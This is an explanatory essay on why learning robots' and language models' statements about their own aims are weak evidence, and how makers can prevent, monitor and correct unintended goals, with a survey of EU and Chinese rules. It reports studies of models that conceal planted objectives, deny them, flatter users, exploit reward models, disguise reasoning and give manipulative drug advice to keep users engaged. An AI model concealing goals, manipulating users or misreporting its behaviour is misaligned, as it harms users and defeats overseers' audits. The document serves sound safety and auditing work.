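Suppose one robot tutor in ten has learned to prolong lessons, so the odds that a given tutor has this goal are 1 to 9. If 99% of tutors with the goal and 99% of those without it would deny having it, a denial leaves the odds at 1 to 9. Someone who ignores this can conclude from an alarming statement that a robot has a goal, or from a reassuring one that it doesn't.

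### Sophia's remarks about humans

David Hanson, founder of Hanson Robotics, demonstrated his company's humanlike robot Sophia at a festival in Texas in 2016. According to Mic's *Startlingly Creepy and Lifelike Robot Named Sophia Wants to "Destroy All Humans"*, he jokingly asked whether it wanted to destroy humans and added "please say 'no'". Digital Trends' *'I will destroy all humans,' Audrey Hepburn-inspired robot tells its creator* quotes the robot's reply as "Ok. I will destroy all humans."

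That reply accepts an order, although Hanson had asked a question. A simple rule that turns "Do you want to do X?" into "OK, I will do X" would produce it, and would respond the same way to any other task. Freethink's *Sophia the robot talks Elon Musk, climate change, and more* describes Sophia's software as a mix of AI and scripting. None of these accounts identifies which part produced the remark, or describes Sophia doing anything to carry it out. The remark is therefore very weak evidence of a goal.

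Sophia's later remarks were friendlier. When an interviewer for the World Economic Forum (2017) asked whether it liked human beings, it said it loved them but was not sure it understood why yet. Asked about its earlier remark, it claimed to have "only the purest altruistic intentions". Fortune's *Elon Musk Just Got Trolled by an AI Bot* (2017) describes another interview, in which Sophia said its AI was designed around human values such as kindness.

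These answers are no better evidence of a robot's aims than the threat. The World Economic Forum's interviewer noted that the questions Sophia asked him could easily have been scripted, and the same is true of a declaration of love. A writer could reverse a robot's stated opinion of humanity by changing one line, without changing anything else the robot does.

### Why words and actions can differ

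If a robot tutor's language model only puts a separate policy's decisions into words, it can generate the explanation that the child needs more practice regardless of why the policy continued the lesson. The explanation may sound sensible because the model was trained on many explanations by teachers.

Training can change what a model says without changing what it does. In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on 770 short conversations in which it answered a school-level question, sometimes wrongly, and then truthfully said whether its answer had been correct. They then gave it longer tasks, with instructions that included a secret objective and an order to keep it confidential. In one task, it acted as a tutor and its secret objective was to get the user's email address.

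Without the extra training, the model always denied having a secret objective. With it, interrogation detected secret objectives with an F1 score of 0.98, where 1 is perfect and both missed cases and false alarms lower the score. This could mean, for example, that the model admitted a secret objective in 97% of the conversations where it had one and 1% of those where it did not. If those rates applied to the tutors above, an admission would raise the probability that a tutor had the goal from 10% to about 92%. But the training did not significantly change how often the model achieved its secret objective.

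Such rates may not apply to a goal a robot has learned by accident, because that goal would not be in the robot's instructions. The model only had to report a secret objective it had been told.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained language models to have hidden behaviours, such as steering conversations towards emotional attachment. The models often confessed when asked. Further training made confessions much rarer, but the models still showed the behaviours more strongly than the original model did.

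Listeners' approval can also influence what a model says about itself. People who rate a companion robot's replies will probably prefer "I only want you to be happy" to "I tend to keep you talking", whichever is true. Li and colleagues found that questions about harm worked less well than questions about hidden objectives. They suspect that training on human feedback makes models less likely to call themselves harmful or unsafe.

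### Reasons written before the answer

Many language models can write out their reasoning before they reply. This reasoning looks more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards, because the model has not yet given an answer. Williams and colleagues examined such reasoning in a chatbot trained on feedback from simulated users. A tenth of these users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging their harmful urges. The training had not used written reasoning.

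One simulated user was a restaurant owner who had given up methamphetamine three days earlier and feared that exhaustion would make him lose his job. When the chatbot's notes described him as dependent on its guidance, it reasoned that he needed the drug to keep his job, and that validating his beliefs would keep him coming back. When the notes described him as open to other ways of managing stress, it planned to help him avoid a relapse.

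The model almost always justified harmful advice by appealing to the user's welfare. Williams and colleagues tried to rule out this justification by adding a note that thousands of doctors were certain the drug would kill the user. The model still recommended the drug in 19 of 20 attempts, once after misreading the note as a warning that he would die *without* it. The remaining attempt was the only time in their analysis that written reasoning led the model away from harmful advice.

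When the researchers asked the model to justify harmful replies afterwards, it reliably described them as harmless. But when they asked whether recommending drug use was ever excusable, it answered no. A tester who asked only the general question would have seen no sign of the problem.

Williams and colleagues call this pattern *RL-induced motivated reasoning*, where RL stands for reinforcement learning. Training has rewarded a certain kind of answer, and the model finds a justification for it, much as people find arguments for what they already want to do. The researchers speculate that the justifications the model learned to give users carry over into its private reasoning.

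Williams and colleagues draw no firm conclusion about whether the model intended to manipulate people, because earlier studies had found that written reasoning may not reflect how a model chose its answer. If the reasoning were accurate, a plan to validate someone's beliefs so that he keeps coming back would be evidence of that intent.

The researchers' prompt is another reason for caution. Milder prompts produced only vague claims about benefiting the user, so they told the model to keep asking itself why until it reached "the root of my motivation". A model told to do this will write down some motive whether or not that motive influenced its reply. In one rare case, the model wrote that it wanted control and power over the user's life. This could describe what drove its advice, or it could be a motive typical of manipulative characters in stories.

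### When the reasoning misleads a reader

Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, distinguish unfaithful reasoning, which does not reflect how the model reached its answer, from motivated reasoning, which works towards a conclusion the model already favours. Motivated reasoning can faithfully reflect how the model reached its answer and still mislead readers.

Howe and Carroll trained a small Llama model in five settings. In one, they trained it to prefer an immediate reward to a larger, later one. They then gave it written principles that required the opposite of what it was trained to do. As training progressed, the models followed the principles less and increasingly twisted them to support what they had learned to do. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, rated how motivated the reasoning was on a five-point scale. One author rated 50 of the same cases and was within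 a point of Gemini's score in 46.

The researchers also had an untrained copy of the small model check whether answers followed the principles. It sometimes correctly flagged a violation when shown only the answer, but approved the same answer when also shown the reasoning. This became more common as training went on. Gemini was a much better checker, and the reasoning misled it in at most two of about 60 cases.

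A tester should judge what a robot did before reading its explanation. Trying to train away bad reasoning can make matters worse. In a 2025 study by Baker and colleagues, cited by Howe and Carroll, models learned to disguise their reasoning when training penalised its content.

### Tendencies that models can describe

Some of a model's self-reports do contain information that could not have come from guesswork. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) invented 100 characters, each with a different kind of choice to make. One character, Macbeth, was buying a flat. His preferences were five random weights between −100 and +100, for features such as ceiling height. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini learned from 50 choices by each character but were not given the weights.

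The researchers then asked both models to make new choices on behalf of the characters, and separately to report how heavily they weighed each feature. The reported weights correlated with the weights that best explained the models' choices at 0.54 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-4o-mini, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. For the original models, which had not learned the preferences, the correlations were 0.10 and −0.01, so the answers could not have come from common sense. After the models practised reporting weights for half of the characters, the correlations for the other half rose to 0.74 and 0.75.

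Even so, a correlation of 0.54 leaves about 70% of the variation in the weights unexplained. A tester could use such a report to decide what to examine first, but would still need to do the examination.

Models can also report simpler tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which models trained to make risky choices called themselves risk-seeking when asked. It is less clear whether these models detect something about themselves. *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (2025) found that a very small addition to a model's weights could produce this kind of self-description. The same change that makes a model choose risky options might also make it favour the word "risky", without the model inspecting its own tendencies. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language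 Models* instead takes a similar result, obtained with a fixed change to the model's internal activity, as a sign of a real introspective mechanism.

Under either explanation, a self-report could be useful as long as it matched the model's behaviour. But if the words are only a side effect of training, there is less reason to expect them to stay accurate when the model learns something else.

### Audits of planted objectives

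Researchers can test methods for finding hidden goals by planting one in a model and asking teams of investigators to look for it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite a 2025 experiment by Marks and colleagues, who trained a language model to exploit the biases of reward models and to conceal that it did so. Three of four teams found the goal.

For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri and colleagues produced 56 language models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. Another language model investigated each one and made ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. An investigation succeeded if any guess was right, which is a generous standard. The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of attempts when it could only hold ordinary conversations. The best additional tool, which had the model under investigation continue many different texts outside the usual chat format, raised this to 58.0%.

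Ordinary conversation reliably exposed flattery and emotional bonding, two behaviours that matter in a companion robot. Both were evident in the models' replies, although the replies rarely included an admission of either. But when the researchers altered the models' internal activity to make them more honest, the replies often included admissions of faults the models did not have. The investigator followed these false leads, and its success rate fell to 22.3%.

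Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Introspection Adapters*, trained a small add-on that makes a model describe behaviours it has learned. The investigator using this tool succeeded in 59% of attempts on the *AuditBench* models. Shenoy and colleagues give 53% for the next-best method, but Sheshadri and colleagues report 58.0% for theirs, so the advantage may be very small.

They also tested the add-on with a model that had 52 behaviours, all serving the hidden aim of earning high scores from reward models. Over 100 questions, the model admitted to 16 of these behaviours with the add-on and two without it, but never mentioned the aim. A robot tutor might similarly admit to offering dinosaur stories, telling jokes and saying goodbye slowly without mentioning that all three prolong the lesson.

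The add-on also produced false alarms. On two models trained to hide some of their abilities, 33.0% of responses described behaviour of this kind, but so did 15.8% of responses from models without that behaviour. One such response roughly doubles the odds that a model has the behaviour, so a tester who started with a probability of 10% would raise it to about 19%. That is enough to justify another test, but not to conclude that the model has the goal.

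Planted behaviours are also easier to study than accidental ones, because the researchers know what the model should report. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) collected 213 publicly available models that had been further trained for various tasks. They used 1,523 test prompts to measure how this training had changed each model's compliance with harmful requests, then trained add-ons to report the changes. The add-ons worked to some extent on models and types of harm they had not been trained on. This study is closer to the problem of unintended goals, although a change in compliance is easier to measure and describe than a goal.

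### Stated and revealed preferences

A *stated preference* is what someone claims to prefer, and a *revealed preference* is what their choices show. Comparing the two in a machine is difficult because a model's description of itself may be correct even if it is just a description of AI systems in general.

In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) measured 12 models from six companies on nine sets of tests covering sycophancy, lying under pressure and other behaviours. They asked the models to predict how often they would do these things in different situations. As a control, they also asked the same questions about capable AI agents in general.

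| Source of the prediction | Correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| Its answer about itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the same description | 0.16 |
| Its answer about itself, given the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, given the exact test questions | 0.28 |
| Other models' answers about themselves, given the exact test questions | 0.35 |
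| Other models' measured behaviour | 0.53 |

A model's answers about itself were no more useful for predicting its behavior than its answers about AI in general, and less useful than observing other models. In one test, Llama-3.3-70B predicted that it would never, in any subject, abandon a correct answer under pressure, but it sometimes did.

Models that saw only a description of the situation predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The largest models did not predict their own behaviour detectably better than the smaller ones did, though the study was too small to rule out a modest improvement.

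Earlier studies disagree about whether stated preferences predict behaviour, and Blandfort and Pawar point out that those studies lacked these comparisons. Their result is compatible with that of Plunkett and colleagues, whose models reported specific preferences they had just learned from many examples. Blandfort and Pawar instead asked about tendencies across many situations, which the models had never practised describing. A robot's unintended goal would usually be a tendency of this kind.

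### Checking a robot's statements

A robot's statement is useful to a tester if it predicts something the tester can observe. The table applies this to a robot tutor.

| Statement | How to check it | What a mismatch shows |
|---|---|---|
| "I stop when she knows the words." | Count how often the tutor stops once she has mastered them | The statement does not describe the policy |
| "I kept going because she looked sad." | Repeat the situation with her expression hidden from the tutor | If it still keeps going, her expression was not necessary |
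| "Nobody told me to keep her talking." | Read the tutor's instructions and stored notes | The tutor's account of its own inputs is wrong |
| "I care about her." | Agree first on what the tutor would do differently if this were true | Nothing, until the statement predicts something |

The tester should write down the prediction, preferably as a number, before watching the robot. If the tutor claims to extend only 5% of lessons after the child has mastered the words, but extends 36 of 40 in the behavioural test, the tester should rely on the count.

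The mismatch shows that the tutor describes itself inaccurately, but not that it is lying. The component that speaks may have no access to the policy, or it may be describing how tutors usually behave. The mismatch also does not show that the tutor has an unintended goal, since a robot can misdescribe a simple habit. Whether it has such a goal still has to be judged by what it does when its usual way of prolonging a lesson is blocked.

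When a robot tutor's statement about its aims matches its behaviour, the tester should ask an unrelated language model what a typical robot tutor would do. If the model gives the same answer, the match is no evidence that the tutor can report anything particular to itself, so the tester shouldn't rely on the tutor's statements to reveal an unusual goal. The tester should test for the behaviour such a goal would produce, whether the tutor admits to the goal or denies it.

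The comparison has to be repeated when the robot learns something new. Blandfort and Pawar trained four models on records of the models' own behaviour, and the models got better at predicting themselves on the kind of question they had practised. But the training also changed how the models behaved, so their answers partly described their earlier behaviour.

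## Preventing and correcting unintended goals

Before a learning robot meets anyone, the team building it chooses which parts of its behaviour people's reactions can change. That choice affects which learning signals are safe, how much checking each update needs and what the team has to monitor afterwards.

### What the robot may change

The cautious option is to fix the robot's goals and let it adapt only its manner, its timing or the difficulty of its material. For example, if a reading tutor has four settings each for speaking speed, story difficulty and number of hints, a team can try all 64 combinations before release. Tega came close to this design, since its policy chose only which book to read.

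Such limits offer less protection than they appear to. Suppose a fixed rule tells the tutor to continue until the child has mastered the day's words. If longer lessons bring more reward, the tutor can learn to pick stories that are slightly too hard, and the rule then keeps the lesson going. The team should work out what each adjustable setting can influence, and add a limit that no setting affects, such as ending every lesson after 20 minutes. Restricting the robot to a short list of actions doesn't rule out bad habits either, as Pepper's constant handshaking showed.

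Retraining the whole policy allows bigger improvements than adjusting settings. A robot tutor might discover that one child learns best by correcting the robot's mistakes, an option no designer had thought to include in the settings. But nobody can list everything a retrained policy might do, so the team has to judge it from samples of its behaviour. If the maker trains on pooled data, a fault also reaches every home at once.

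If children use a robot without an adult nearby, it seems better to let the robot adapt a few settings during use and to retrain the whole policy only at the maker's premises, where there is time for tests. The drawback is that the robot will adjust more slowly to an unusual child.

### What the robot should learn from

Smiles, praise and thumbs-up ratings are plentiful and immediate, but a robot can increase them by flattery. Later outcomes, such as whether a child still knows a word a week after the lesson, are harder to influence that way, but they are scarce. Suppose children remember 60% of words with one teaching method and 70% with another. A team would need about 700 results, 350 per method, to have an 80% chance of detecting this difference. One child taking a ten-word test each week would take 70 weeks to provide them, while 70 children would take one week. Later outcomes are therefore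 much more useful to a maker with many users than to a robot that learns from one family.

A compromise is to ask people for their rating in hindsight, after they have seen what happened. Take a robot that falsely confirms a flight booking, with some invented ratings. Users who never discover the lie rate the robot 0.9, and those who do discover it rate it 0. An honest report that the booking failed gets 0.5. If everyone rates immediately, the lie earns more. If a share *d* of users has found out before rating, the lie earns

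0.9 × (1 − d)

which is less than 0.5 once *d* exceeds about 44%. Almost everyone discovers a false confirmation eventually, so hindsight ratings should discourage it. They would do much less against subtle steering, such as the chatbot's discouraging remarks about the weather.

The ratings of Claude conversations fit this pattern, since users marked down conversations that had distorted their actions but not those that had distorted their picture of reality. This evidence is observational and doesn't show what a model trained on hindsight ratings would learn. Cursor may find out with its programming model, Composer. Jackson and colleagues expect users to give less frequent but clearer feedback as Composer takes on longer tasks, because they will be judging finished work. They have not yet published results on this.

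Independent judges assess the robot's work without talking to it, so it has little chance to flatter them. They can still misjudge what they see, as raters did when a simulated hand only appeared to hold an object. It helps to show them evidence the robot doesn't control, such as a child's written answers or a booking tool's log. Independent judges are also expensive and may not know what a particular family wants.

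These signals can serve different purposes. A robot tutor could use a child's expression to adjust its pace and her later test results to choose its stories, while judges check a sample of lessons. The team should also keep at least one measure out of training, because once a robot has been trained to raise a measure, a rise in that measure is weak evidence that the robot has become more useful.

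### Who approves a change

A person can approve every change when one robot works in one classroom, although the teacher who supervised the SPARC robot sometimes had too little time to judge its proposals. If 10,000 robots each updated nightly, checking the updates for two minutes each would take about 333 hours a day.

People who compare each version of the robot only with the previous one can miss a slow drift. If every weekly version makes lessons 1% longer, no single comparison looks alarming, but after 70 versions the lessons are about twice as long. Also comparing every version with one fixed early version would reveal the drift.

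When updates are released in batches, a few people have time to examine each new version before everyone receives it. This check fails if they don't test for the relevant fault, or if they set aside a warning because the figures look good. Both happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. OpenAI has since promised to treat problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality as grounds for blocking a release, even if the only evidence is testers' impressions and the user trial went well. It also promised to test for sycophancy and said it might let volunteers try some versions early. These changes are sensible, but the commitments, made in May 2025, don't show that the new process works.

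Automatic updating is the fastest option. Cursor, for example, has released new versions of Composer every five hours. Jackson and colleagues argue that speed also improves safety, because training on reactions to an older version makes a behaviour more likely to grow past the point where it helps. However, release tests detect only the problems they measure, and Cursor found the fall in Composer's editing through monitoring.

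Frequent updates also make it hard to use evidence that takes time to collect. If a maker updated a tutor every five hours and tested what children remembered a week later, it would have released 33 newer versions before the first result came in. Automatic updating is easiest to defend when users notice faults quickly and can undo the damage, as a programmer can by rejecting an edit. It is harder to defend for a tutor used by five-year-olds, who can't do either.

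### What to watch

A serious fault can barely change an average. If lessons grow from 15 to 30 minutes for 2% of children, the average lesson grows by only 18 seconds. A team that also looks at results by age, first language or class may see the problem immediately if the affected children are concentrated in one of those groups.

A robot may learn to target a group that its developers would not think to monitor. One chatbot trained on simulated users, for example, learned to target people who liked red. A partial remedy is to rank users by how much their own lessons have changed and examine the top 2%, regardless of which group they belong to. Some of these changes will be due to chance. If a team checks 50 independent groups, each with a 5% rate of false alarms, it has a 92% chance of at least one false alarm when nothing is wrong. The team should therefore confirm any alarm on new data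 before concluding that the robot is at fault.

Cursor is exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. Each version would need separate monitoring, with less data available to do it. Monitoring can also reduce privacy, since a maker must record children's first languages to compare them on that basis.

A sudden fall in a normal activity is a useful warning because the team can look for it without guessing in advance what the robot will do instead. For Composer the activity was editing code, and for a robot tutor it could be finishing on time, correcting a child's mistake or admitting that it didn't hear the child. Even a fall in complaints is worth checking, since a robot can avoid complaints by skipping the work that prompts them.

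The intended goal and a likely alternative may never require different actions in ordinary use, so to tell which one the robot has learned, the team has to create situations where they do.

| Intended goal | Likely rival | Situation to create |
|---|---|---|
| Teach the day's words | Make lessons long | The child knows every word after five minutes |
| Keep the owner company | Keep her talking | She says she is about to phone a friend |
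| Tidy the room | Reduce visible clutter | A half-finished jigsaw belongs on the table |

Designers have to keep exact copies of these tests out of training. Otherwise the tutor might learn to stop when a child knows every word after five minutes but carry on when she knows them after nine.

### What to do about a fault

The most urgent task is to limit the harm, usually by restoring an earlier version before anyone fully understands the cause, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o. A maker can do this only if it has kept a working copy of that version and can still reach every robot.

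Restoring a tutor's earlier policy doesn't undo the other effects of the bad period. The tutor's memory may still hold notes from that time, such as "stays longer for dinosaurs", which the team should also review or delete. The child may also have become used to 40-minute lessons. If she protests at a 15-minute one, a tutor that learns from her protests could acquire the fault again.

To correct specification gaming, the team needs a better learning signal, and to correct goal misgeneralization, it needs more varied training. In either case, retraining from a version that predates the fault is safer than training the faulty version further, which may suppress the behaviour the team has noticed while leaving the robot other ways to reach the same outcome.

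A removed behaviour can come back in another form, as happened when a filter blocked a chatbot's false booking confirmations. The team should therefore measure the outcome as well as the behaviour it removed. If a robot tutor prolonged lessons with extra stories, the testers should count every minute after the child has mastered the words, whether stories, games or long goodbyes fill it. Rare faults need a lot of testing. A team needs about 300 lessons without a fault to be 95% confident that faults occur in fewer than 1% of lessons.

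### A plan for the reading tutor

Suppose a maker has several hundred robot reading tutors in schools. Each lesson should last 15 minutes, or up to 20 if the child has not yet mastered the day's words. The thresholds below are invented, and a real team would set them from a trial.

| Stage | Measure | Alarm threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| What may change: pace and story difficulty, but not the time limit | Lessons in which the child has not mastered the words by minute 15 | 6 of one child's last 10 | Return the difficulty to its starting level |
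| What to learn from: a word test one week later | Score on a separate reading test that earns no reward | A fall of 5% in a term when the reward rises | Stop updates and examine the signal |
| Who approves: staff, in a monthly batch check | Lessons the tutor extends out of 100 in which the child already knows the words | More than 5 | Withhold the new version |
| What to watch: ages, first languages and classes, as well as the average | Minutes of lesson after mastery | An average above 2 in any group, two weeks running | Freeze learning for that group and review its lessons |
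| After a fault: restore, correct and retrain | Minutes after mastery, whatever fills them | An average 0.5 above the restored version's | Keep the restored version and look for the cause again |

The alarm for story difficulty will sometimes be false, which is tolerable because resetting the difficulty does little harm. A child who normally needs extra time in a quarter of her lessons will, by chance, need it in at least six out of ten about 2% of the time. Withholding a version does more harm, so the batch check uses more lessons. A version that extends 2% of lessons unnecessarily would fail the check about 1.5% of the time, and one that extends 12% unnecessarily would pass about as rarely.

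A teacher or tester should judge when the child has mastered the words. If this were decided from the tutor's own records, a tutor that often misheard children could record mastery late and prolong their lessons without triggering an alarm based on minutes taught after mastery.

### Who answers for what a product learns after sale

European law puts most of the responsibility on the manufacturer. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) sets out liability for defective products, including software, that reach the market after 8 December 2026. An older directive continues to cover earlier products. The new directive has been adopted but takes effect through national legislation, which member states must pass by 9 December 2026. A court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability to continue learning after sale.

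A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist when the product reached the market. It loses this defence if the defect is due to software, or to the lack of a necessary safety update, within its control. The directive treats a manufacturer that can supply updates as having control. A maker that can update its robots will therefore find it hard to escape liability by arguing that a robot learned the fault later, as when a tutor begins prolonging lessons in its third month. The directive doesn't specifically mention faults that a robot learned from its owner's praise, so courts may still have to decide how these rules apply to them.

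A court may reduce the maker's liability if an injured owner was partly at fault, but not merely because a third party contributed to the harm, such as a visitor who taught the robot something dangerous. If a faulty language model makes a robot defective, the model's supplier can be liable as well as the robot's maker.

A family will rarely be able to prove what a robot learned, so the directive lets a court order the maker to disclose relevant evidence once the family has presented a plausible case. If the maker fails to comply, the court must presume a defect. The maker can try to rebut that presumption, so it has a good reason to keep old versions and training records. It can also argue that scientific knowledge at the time did not allow anyone to discover the defect, although member states may remove this defence.

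Under the directive, people can claim compensation for death, injury, property damage, and the destruction or corruption of data not used for professional purposes. Injury includes psychological harm only if it is medically recognised. A child who only sat through some needless lessons would have no claim.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) on machinery is also adopted law, and most of it applies from 20 January 2027. Before selling machinery with "self-evolving behaviour", manufacturers must assess its foreseeable hazards. The machine's control system must keep it within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times. The manufacturer must also prevent changes to settings or rules that could create a hazard, including changes the machine makes while learning. Learning systems that perform safety functions, such as stopping an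 arm when someone comes close, must undergo special assessment procedures.

These requirements suit a strong robot that has learned to grip people's hands too often, but they apply poorly to a robot tutor that prolongs lessons, because the tutor stays within its task and injures nobody. The regulation also excludes household appliances and information technology equipment that fall under certain other European rules, so it may not cover every companion robot.

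China has dealt more directly with emotional influence, though its most specific texts on robots do not yet bind manufacturers. *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (段, 王 and colleagues, 2026) lists two sets of rules that China adopted in April 2026. One covers ethics reviews of AI projects and took effect on 2 April. The other covers AI services that offer sustained, humanlike emotional interaction, and took effect on 15 July. According to Eastern Eye's *No romance without consent* (2026), rules that China introduced in July also ban minors from virtual romances in companion apps.

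On 30 November 2026, China's science ministry published ethical guidelines for developing intelligent robots. El Comercio's *China lanzará ley para limitar el "acompañamiento emocional excesivo" de robots humanoides* describes them as recommendations. The guidelines state that developers must not optimise robots for longer use or stronger emotional attachment, according to *China issues ethical guidelines for intelligent robot R&D to promote responsible innovation* in the state newspaper Global Times. For robots that keep learning, developers should define when a person must give confirmation. IT之家's *我国发布伦理指引规范智能机器人研发，明确以人为本等 5 项基本原则* adds that the guidelines call for a new risk assessment when a robot receives a major update or becomes more autonomous.

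The guideline on objectives would rule out rewarding a robot for minutes of conversation, which removes one obvious cause of unintended goals. It would not be enough on its own, because a robot tutor rewarded for smiles could still learn to prolong lessons if longer lessons contained more smiles.

On 2 December, China's industry ministry proposed a mandatory standard on the ethical design of humanoid robots. It would limit "excessive emotional companionship" and forbid robots to encourage emotional dependence. Global Times' *China's MIIT proposes mandatory ethics standard* (2026) reports that it would also let users turn off a robot's emotional mode with one touch. unwire.hk's *中國擬訂人形機械人倫理標準 限制過度情感陪伴* (2026) reports that the ministry was still consulting, until 9 December, on a plan to create the standard, and El Comercio reports that drafting may take 18 months. The drafters will have to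 decide how much companionship is excessive and how an inspector could measure it. The plan covers only humanoid robots, so a round, knitted companion such as Nicobo could fall outside it.
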